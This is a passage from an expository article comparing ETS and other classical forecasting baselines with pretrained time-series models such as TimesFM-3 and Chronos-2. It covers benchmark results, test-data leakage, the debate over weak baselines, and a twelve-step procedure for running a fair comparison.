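From the third year ahead, AutoETS had a better worst case than TimesFM-3, but in the typical combination TimesFM-3 was still closer to the best method than AutoARIMA was. Coverage of TimesFM-3's 80% intervals fell from 79% in the first year to 76% in the last two years, while coverage of AutoETS's intervals stayed at about 78%.

The S-shaped series with 200 observations had already levelled off near a value of 200, and a sensible forecast would continue at that level. All three pretrained models tested forecast a decline instead. By the 48th period, the average forecast had fallen to 146 for Chronos-2, 128 for TimesFM-3 and 98 for the older TimesFM-2.5. Their MASE was 5.3, 8.4 and 12.2, compared with 2.4 for AutoETS and 1.1 for the seasonal naive forecast, which here repeated the last value. Ebrahim and colleagues could not tell what in the networks caused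 these declining forecasts. An ETS model can also forecast such a series badly, but the forecaster can trace the error to a trend or damping factor and change it.

Other pretrained models did not share TimesFM-3's small worst-case ratio at short horizons. In the main experiment, TimesFM-2.5 (2.18) and TiRex (2.24) had worst-case ratios close to AutoARIMA's 2.22, while Chronos-2 had a higher one, 2.75. AutoETS had the highest of these, 3.50. A high leaderboard rank therefore does not guarantee that a pretrained model is safe on every kind of series.

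*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), which scores models separately on eight structural features of time series, found similar gaps in a different model, Toto 2.0. On GIFT-Eval's long-horizon tasks, Toto 2.0's error was 30% higher than the seasonal naive forecast's on one feature and 2% higher on another. On the feature with the 30% gap, even the ordinary naive forecast did better than Toto 2.0. At medium horizons, Toto 2.0 was 8% worse than seasonal naive on one feature, while Chronos-2 beat seasonal naive on all eight. On the short-horizon tasks, the pretrained models did not do worse than seasonal naive on any feature.

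### Real monthly series

Ebrahim and colleagues then took 1,000 monthly series from M4, each with at least 120 past observations, and forecast the official 18-month test period. They repeated this using only the last 24 or 48 observations of each series, keeping the MASE denominator the same. The pretrained models' training data may have included some of these series.

| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Full history |
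|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.916 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.087 | 0.952 | 0.917 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.929 |
| Mean of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.929 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.939 |
| AutoETS | 1.129 | 0.996 | 0.966 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

AutoETS was 4% less accurate than TimesFM-3 with the full history, and the classical combination matched TimesFM-3 exactly. In a related test with up to three forecast origins per series, TimesFM-3 beat AutoETS on 54% of the series, so it is only slightly more likely than AutoETS to be the better choice for any one such series.

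On M4 series with 24 months of data, AutoETS was 8% behind TimesFM-3 but well ahead of the seasonal naive forecast, the reverse of its result on the simulated ETS series. The M4 series have stronger trends, so missing the seasonality adds less error and ignoring the trend, as the seasonal naive forecast does, adds more. The failure of AutoETS on two years of simulated data is a warning about strongly seasonal data in particular.

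Several methods from 2018 still beat the pretrained models on these series. The M4 runner-up, which weighted classical forecasts by the features of each series, had a MASE of 0.889 and an OWA of 0.831, compared with OWAs of 0.862 for TimesFM-3 and 0.900 for AutoETS. Ebrahim and colleagues also found that the simulation could not predict which M4 series would suit TimesFM-3 better than AutoARIMA. For each real series they looked up the ten most similar simulated ones, and the predicted and actual advantages had a correlation of only 0.06. The simulation is useful for finding weaknesses in a method, but it gives little help in choosing one for a particular series.

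### Recent data and other fields

To test models on data they could not have memorised, Ebrahim and colleagues used 101 monthly US economic series from FRED-MD. They forecast January 2025 to June 2026 from the preceding 240 months. The training data sources documented by TimesFM-3's developers end in 2023.

| Method | Mean MASE | Median MASE | Mean MASE from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoARIMA | 0.540 | 0.411 | 0.722 |
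| TiRex | 0.556 | 0.439 | 0.746 |
| Mean of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 0.556 | 0.445 | 0.756 |
| AutoETS | 0.572 | 0.455 | 0.774 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.593 | 0.424 | 0.808 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.607 | 0.426 | 0.857 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.896 | 0.664 | 1.145 |

TimesFM-3 was significantly better than the seasonal naive forecast, but statistical tests found no significant difference between it and any other method. AutoETS had a lower mean error but a higher median error than TimesFM-3, because TimesFM-3 made large errors on a few series. After the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates, it forecast much larger further falls than occurred, an error that damping in ETS guards against. TimesFM-3 also had about 8% lower pinball loss. With 101 related series over a single period, the tests could easily miss a moderate difference, so "level" here means that the data show no clear winner.

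The TIME benchmark covers more fields, with 50 datasets from 2020 to 2025 that are not in GIFT-Eval. In the comparison by Meyer and colleagues, the MASE ratio to seasonal naive was 0.64 for TimesFM-3 and 0.66 for Chronos-2, similar to their GIFT-Eval ratios of 0.67 and 0.70. This suggests that the models' lead over the seasonal naive forecast does not depend on having seen the benchmark's data. The comparison does not include ETS.

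In Meyer and colleagues' tests of t0-alpha on German day-ahead electricity prices, adding the grid operator's forecasts of demand and of solar and wind output cut the pinball loss by 51%. On daily sales at Rossmann drugstores, adding promotions, holidays and opening days cut it by 43%. The network needed no retraining to use these variables, whereas an ETS model has to estimate their effects from each series separately. Outside variables made t0-alpha less accurate, however, on 11 of the 30 tasks where it received their future values. Macrocosm, an outside group, tested both t0 models on 29 months of hourly electricity prices in Texas, and their average absolute error was 38% lower than that of a lagged-price forecast.

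Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on infectious diseases, the economy, carbon exchange between land and air, and river runoff, and it often matched or beat models that specialists had built for those fields. The contrast with the FRED-MD result suggests that pretrained models gain most where a series has fine-grained patterns or related series that help predict it. Monthly economic data with a long history may have little predictable structure beyond a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern.

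### Computing time and licences

ETS no longer has a clear advantage in speed. On 200 seasonal series of 96 observations, Ebrahim and colleagues found that AutoETS took 107 milliseconds per series on one CPU core. TimesFM-3 took 47 milliseconds on 12 CPU threads and 25 on a consumer graphics card. AutoARIMA, the classical method that did best in their simulation, took 2,370 milliseconds. Petralia and colleagues report that the smallest Timestral model forecasts 106 series of 2,048 observations per second on one core.

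ETS is still easier to deploy and inspect. It stores a few numbers per series, while TimesFM-3 takes up about 1.3 gigabytes of memory regardless of the number of series. Google released TimesFM-3's weights for non-commercial use only, so a firm needs a separate licence to run it in production. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 have Apache 2.0 licences, which permit commercial use.

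## The case for ETS as a baseline, and how to run it fairly

Pretrained models beat ETS by a wide margin on the main benchmarks, and by a few percent or not at all on monthly series. The case for ETS as a baseline therefore cannot depend on it being the most accurate method. Its supporters say that it needs no tuning and little compute, makes explainable forecasts, provides prediction intervals and cannot have trained on the test data.

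### What ETS offers

AutoETS needs only the series and the length of its seasonal cycle, whereas a neural network trained for each dataset can look worse than it is if the training is careless. But AutoETS usually leaves out the seasonal component when given two years of monthly data, and on one set of simulated series the StatsForecast version had more than twice the error of R's. Pretrained models need even less preparation, since TimesFM-3 works without the cycle length. Ease of tuning is therefore a reason to prefer ETS to networks trained for each task, but not to pretrained ones.

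The argument that ETS is fast has weakened in the same way, now that a pretrained model can be faster than AutoETS on an ordinary computer. At the speeds Ebrahim and colleagues measured, a million series would take AutoETS about 30 hours on one processor core, Theta about two and a half hours and the seasonal naive forecast less than one hour. Still, anyone with enough computing power to train or run a neural network can also run ETS, so computing time is no excuse for leaving it out.

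A forecaster can explain an ETS forecast by showing its level, trend and seasonal effect and how each new observation changed them, though this doesn't explain what caused a change, such as a rise in sales. The weaknesses of ETS are also well known, which is useful in a baseline. For example, ETS cannot represent a series that returns to a fixed mean, so if a new method beats it only on such series, readers have a good idea why.

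The prediction intervals of ETS are a weaker argument for using it as a baseline. On 1,000 monthly M4 series, the 80% intervals of AutoETS contained 78% of outcomes and those of TimesFM-3 contained 76%, but TimesFM-3 had a 9% lower (better) interval score. On simulated series, Ebrahim and colleagues found that the coverage of 80% intervals differed from 80% by an average of 10 percentage points for AutoETS, 5 for TimesFM-3 and 14 for the seasonal naive forecast. AutoETS also had a very poor distribution score on GIFT-Eval, which is further evidence against its intervals.

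### Test data that a model has already trained on

ETS estimates its parameters from the history of one series, so holding out the test period prevents leakage. Leakage is still possible with a pretrained model, because its training data may include some of the test series.

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced the data behind 22 pretrained models and identified 401 datasets. Only 6% of them, about 24, had never been part of any model's pretraining or fine-tuning data. Test results on the other 94% can still be valid, because a dataset that one model trained on is a fair test for another that had not. But it cannot be used to compare those two models. Lag-Llama and Timer, for example, trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that Chronos and TimesFM used as an unseen test. Overlaps are also hard to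 find, because collections rename, rescale and shorten the same data. One set of electricity records is called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in another.

GIFT-Eval tested how much overlap between training and test data matters by comparing two versions of a pretrained model called Moirai. One version's training data had no overlap with the test data, while the other's included 0.1% of the test data. The second version's percentage error was lower by 8 points at short horizons, 15 at medium horizons and 29 at long ones. The advantage also grew with network size, from 4 points for the smallest to 34 for the largest. But the rest of the two versions' training data also differed, and one combination of dataset and network size accounts for a third of the gap at long horizons. The experiment shows that a small overlap can lower error substantially, but the exact figures are less certain.

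A model can also learn about the test period from related series, even if it never trained on the test data. In an experiment that Meyer and colleagues describe, a model forecast metro ridership in Madrid after training only on other forms of public transport. Its average error was 439 when the training series stopped at the start of the test period and 248, or 43% lower, when they continued through it, because the metro and the buses have many of the same busy and quiet days.

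Nearly all the training series in Madrid were closely related to the test series, so Meyer and colleagues also tried a case with a smaller share of related series. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, seven of which were stock indices such as Germany's DAX, and had it forecast the American S&P 500 index through 2020. The average error up to 1 May was 217 points when the seven indices ended in December 2019 and 190 when they continued through 2020. The second model was better in eight of ten training runs, but its advantage disappeared after 1 May, when the crash was over. This evidence comes from one crisis and one small network, and nobody knows how large the effect is in the pretrained models that people use.

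Meyer and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably check what a model was trained on, so the test data should be newer than the latest training data of any model in the comparison. ETS does not need this rule. Developers of forecasting software have tested their defaults on the M3 and M4 series, which may help ETS slightly there, but a procedure with so few settings can hardly memorise the 100,000 series in M4. The error of ETS on an old public dataset is still a usable reference point when a pretrained model's error on that dataset is in doubt.

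### Missing and badly run benchmarks

A weak baseline can exaggerate a new method's advantage as much as leakage can. Bergmeir (2024) made this criticism of pretrained models in *LLMs and Foundational Models*, an article in *Foresight*. According to the summary in Hyndman (2026), *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Bergmeir checked the published results and found that the models were often nowhere near as good as their developers claimed, and that the statistical benchmarks were often badly implemented, selective or missing. In a conference talk, *Fundamental limitations of foundational forecasting models*, Bergmeir (2024) added that training on more data does not always help and that common evaluation practices hide this.

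Hyndman, who helped write R's ets() function, repeated the criticism on 25 August 2026. He accepts that pretrained models have changed how organisations produce forecasts, because one model can serve many datasets without anyone training it, but he does not think anyone has yet shown them to be more accurate in general. He would ask which statistical methods a published comparison included, how the researchers tuned them, and whether they combined the forecasts, as the studies that made these methods strong benchmarks did. He made these points in general terms, six days before Google released TimesFM-3, so they are questions to ask about the newest results and don't refute them.

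Olivares, Wolff and colleagues (2025) tested this criticism in *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models*. They used 15 collections of series from M1, M3, M4 and a tourism competition, and carefully set up the statistical methods for each data frequency. Either AutoARIMA or a median of four classical models, including ETS, had the lowest error on 11 of the 15 collections. Excluding TimesFM, which had trained on M4, the classical methods beat the best pretrained models by 8.2% on the distribution score and 20% on MASE.

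These collections are mostly yearly, quarterly and monthly, which suits classical methods, and the pretrained models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones have since matched a classical combination on monthly M4 data. Leakage may also have affected the study's results, because TimesFM had trained on M4. Its distribution score was 31% better than the classical median's on the monthly M4 series (0.066 against 0.096), but only 6% better on the monthly M3 series (0.089 against 0.095). Leakage would explain the difference, though Chronos-Bolt had also trained on M4 and scored 0.108 there, worse than the classical median.

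### Where ETS alone is too weak

The critics are defending statistical baselines in general, and ETS is often not the strongest of them. On fev-bench, AutoARIMA and the median of four classical methods both had lower errors than AutoETS. In the simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, AutoARIMA was the only classical method that TimesFM-3 did not clearly beat: TimesFM-3 was significantly better than AutoARIMA in 11 of the 36 combinations of process and length, and significantly worse in 9. However, AutoARIMA took 22 times as much computing time as AutoETS.

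ETS also makes no use of outside variables or of other series. On collections of related series, a comparison with ETS alone leaves out a fast and strong competitor, LightGBM, the tree-based method that won M5. In tests by Shchur and colleagues, LightGBM's MASE was 22% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's, while AutoETS's was 2% lower. Both took about the same time, 3.0 and 3.5 seconds per 100 series. If a paper compares a network trained on thousands of related products only with ETS, readers can't tell how much of any improvement comes from the network and how much from learning across products.

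Hourly data are a further problem, because ets() cannot model their weekly cycle. TBATS can do better, as can a seasonal naive forecast that repeats the same hour of the previous week. If ETS is the only baseline on such data, almost any method that models that cycle will look impressive.

### The reply of those who build pretrained models

Shchur and colleagues, who work on the Chronos models at Amazon, address part of the criticism with their benchmark. It includes several statistical methods and a combination of them, and Chronos-2 clearly beat them all. To deal with leakage, they require anyone who submits a pretrained model to report which test datasets it trained on, and they replace its scores on those tasks with those of Chronos-Bolt, an older model with no reported overlap. The ranking did not change when they instead left out Moirai-2.0, because its overlap was too large, and dropped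 the ten tasks that any other model had reported.

This reply depends on developers knowing and reporting their training data, and it defines overlap narrowly. Shchur and colleagues do not count it as leakage when a model is trained on the hourly version of a dataset and tested on the daily version. Meyer and colleagues do count it in their leakage study, because the two versions have the same trends and seasons. Shchur and colleagues accept that testing on future data would solve this problem, but point out that developers would have to wait months for each result.

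Another Amazon team, Zhang, Ansari and colleagues (2026), argues in *From Big Time Series Forecasting to Foundation Models for Structured Data* that pretrained models are more convenient. A forecasting system usually takes a lot of work on input variables, model selection and tuning, they say, while a pretrained model can forecast new series without task-specific training. They expect companies to run such forecasts directly inside database queries. This saves work compared with networks or tree models that a company has to train itself, but it saves less compared with AutoETS, which also selects its own model. Hyndman would also count the drawbacks of hosting the pretrained model, waiting for its forecasts and depending on its supplier.

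Olivares and colleagues also work at Amazon, so researchers at the same company have reached nearly opposite conclusions. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the data. Almost half of the fev-bench tasks are hourly or finer, while the 15 competition collections contain no hourly data. When Shchur and colleagues gave each data frequency equal weight, the classical median's win rate (how often it beat another method on a task) rose from 46% to 53%. Chronos-2 still won 91% of its comparisons.

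### How the baseline changes the claim

The same forecasts can support very different claims about a model's accuracy, depending on the baseline. On the 1,000 monthly M4 series, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 0.929 when given the full history and 1.046 when given only the last 24 months. The table gives each baseline's MASE and how much lower TimesFM-3's was.

| Baseline | MASE, full history | TimesFM-3 is better by | MASE, last 24 months | TimesFM-3 is better by |
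|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 29% | 1.306 | 20% |
| Theta | 1.006 | 8% | 1.150 | 9% |
| AutoETS | 0.966 | 4% | 1.129 | 7% |
| AutoARIMA | 0.939 | 1% | 1.175 | 11% |
| Mean of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 0.929 | 0% | 1.096 | 5% |

A developer could truthfully report an improvement of 29%, 4% or nothing, depending on the baseline. The 29% mostly reflects the weakness of the seasonal naive forecast, since AutoETS alone improves on it by 26%. AutoARIMA is more accurate than AutoETS with the full history but less accurate with 24 months, so a researcher who picks one of them after seeing the results can change the size of the reported improvement.

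AutoETS and the seasonal naive forecast have nearly the same error on fev-bench, so replacing the seasonal naive baseline with AutoETS makes almost no difference. Chronos-2's MASE is 35.5% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's, 34% lower than AutoETS's and 23% lower than the classical median's. A large lead over the strongest classical baseline is much better evidence than a large lead over the weakest.

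Even a given percentage improvement is hard to interpret. *Against Time Series Foundation Models* (shako, 2026) notes that the best pretrained models beat the seasonal naive forecast by only about a third on fev-bench. shako takes this to mean that such series contain little structure left to learn.

Whether cutting the seasonal naive forecast's error by a third is a good result depends on how accurate the best possible forecast is. Suppose a series consists of a fixed seasonal pattern and independent, normally distributed noise. The seasonal naive forecast copies last year's noise into this year's forecast, so its average error is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a forecaster who knows the pattern exactly. Perfect knowledge of the pattern would reduce the error by only 29%. On a series whose changes from one cycle to the next are predictable, a good forecast could remove nearly all of the error.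 A one-third reduction could therefore be close to the limit on some datasets and far from it on others. A percentage improvement over ETS is more informative, because ETS already accounts for the level, the trend and one seasonal pattern.

### How to run the comparison

The steps below draw on the guide by Hewamalage and colleagues and on the problems that came up in the comparisons above.

1. Choose the horizon to fit the decision that depends on the forecast, and use rolling origins. Olivares and colleagues object to benchmarks that stretch the horizons of the M competitions to 10 or 15 times their original length, because no planner needs such forecasts. Give each method only the data that would have been available in time. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a "one-day-ahead" model that uses totals for the whole current day. Nobody can run it before midnight, which is too late for staff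 who go home at five.

2. Refit ETS at every origin, or at least update its states with the new observations. Refitting is the usual practice with R's forecast package, while researchers often retrain a neural network only occasionally and simply feed it the new data. Report what each method received. A fixed-length window makes little difference to ETS, which gives old data little weight anyway, unless the window removes an old break that distorts the fit.

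3. Run the seasonal naive forecast, AutoETS, AutoARIMA and a simple combination together, and choose the combination before seeing any results. Ebrahim and colleagues tried both the mean and the median of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA in their simulations, and the mean was slightly better, with an average MASE of 1.656 against 1.712. M4's Comb benchmark is cheaper to run, but its MASE on the 1,000 monthly series was 0.982, worse than that of AutoETS alone. For related series or outside variables, add LightGBM. For products that seldom sell, add a forecast of zero and the quantiles of each product's own history.

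4. Report the software and its version, the seasonal period, the selection criterion and the set of candidate models. Also report any limit on the length of the history or the running time, and what replaced the forecasts of a method that failed. It is worth refitting a sample of series in a second package. Ebrahim and colleagues found the faulty seasonal parameter in StatsForecast only because they repeated the seasonal experiments in R.

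5. Count the seasonal cycles in each history. With fewer than four, allow only seasonal models if the data are known to be seasonal, and report these series separately. Otherwise a comparison may mostly measure how often AICc dropped the season.

6. Fit all the methods to the same kind of error where the software allows it. Hewamalage and colleagues have come across papers that score methods by absolute error, train the new method on absolute error and train all its rivals on squared error. The rivals then aim at the mean of the possible outcomes while the score rewards the median. If ETS has to keep its usual fitting procedure, report a squared measure such as RMSSE as well.

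7. Report both the mean and the median error, and add a score for the whole distribution. On fev-bench's distribution score, AutoETS won 33% of its comparisons with other methods and the seasonal naive forecast won 20%. Yet the average error of AutoETS was 27% higher than the seasonal naive forecast's, because it did extremely badly on some tasks. Do not rely on charts. A one-step naive forecast drawn over the data looks excellent, because it is the same line moved one period to the right.

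8. Test whether the differences could be due to chance. First average each series' errors over its origins, because overlapping forecasts are not independent. Then compare two methods series by series. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size and checks whether those in favour of one method outweigh the others. A paired t-test checks the average difference, and the two can disagree. On simulated intermittent demand, the t-test put TimesFM-3 ahead of the seasonal naive forecast at every length, while the Wilcoxon test found no difference. TimesFM-3 was slightly worse on about two thirds of the series and much better on a few.

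9. Adjust these tests for the number of comparisons. With 36 tests at the 5% level, about two will look significant by chance. A result without a significant difference does not prove that two methods are equal either. With 200 series per combination, Ebrahim and colleagues estimated that they would probably miss differences smaller than about 6%.

10. Break down the results by frequency, length and type of series, and report each method's worst ratio to the best method alongside its average. The choice of datasets can decide the winner. Meyer and colleagues cite a study in which 46% of the methods could be made to look like the best one by selecting just four datasets.

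11. If the comparison includes a pretrained model, add a test period that begins after the latest training date of any model in it, even if this leaves only a short test. Old public data can still supplement it, as long as the report lists the known overlaps.

12. Report the computing cost, including the hardware, the memory and the time for training and refitting. Thirteen rolling origins mean fitting ETS 13 times, so a million series would take about 16 days on one core, or less than a day on 22 cores. Include the hours that people spent on tuning, which timing tables usually leave out.
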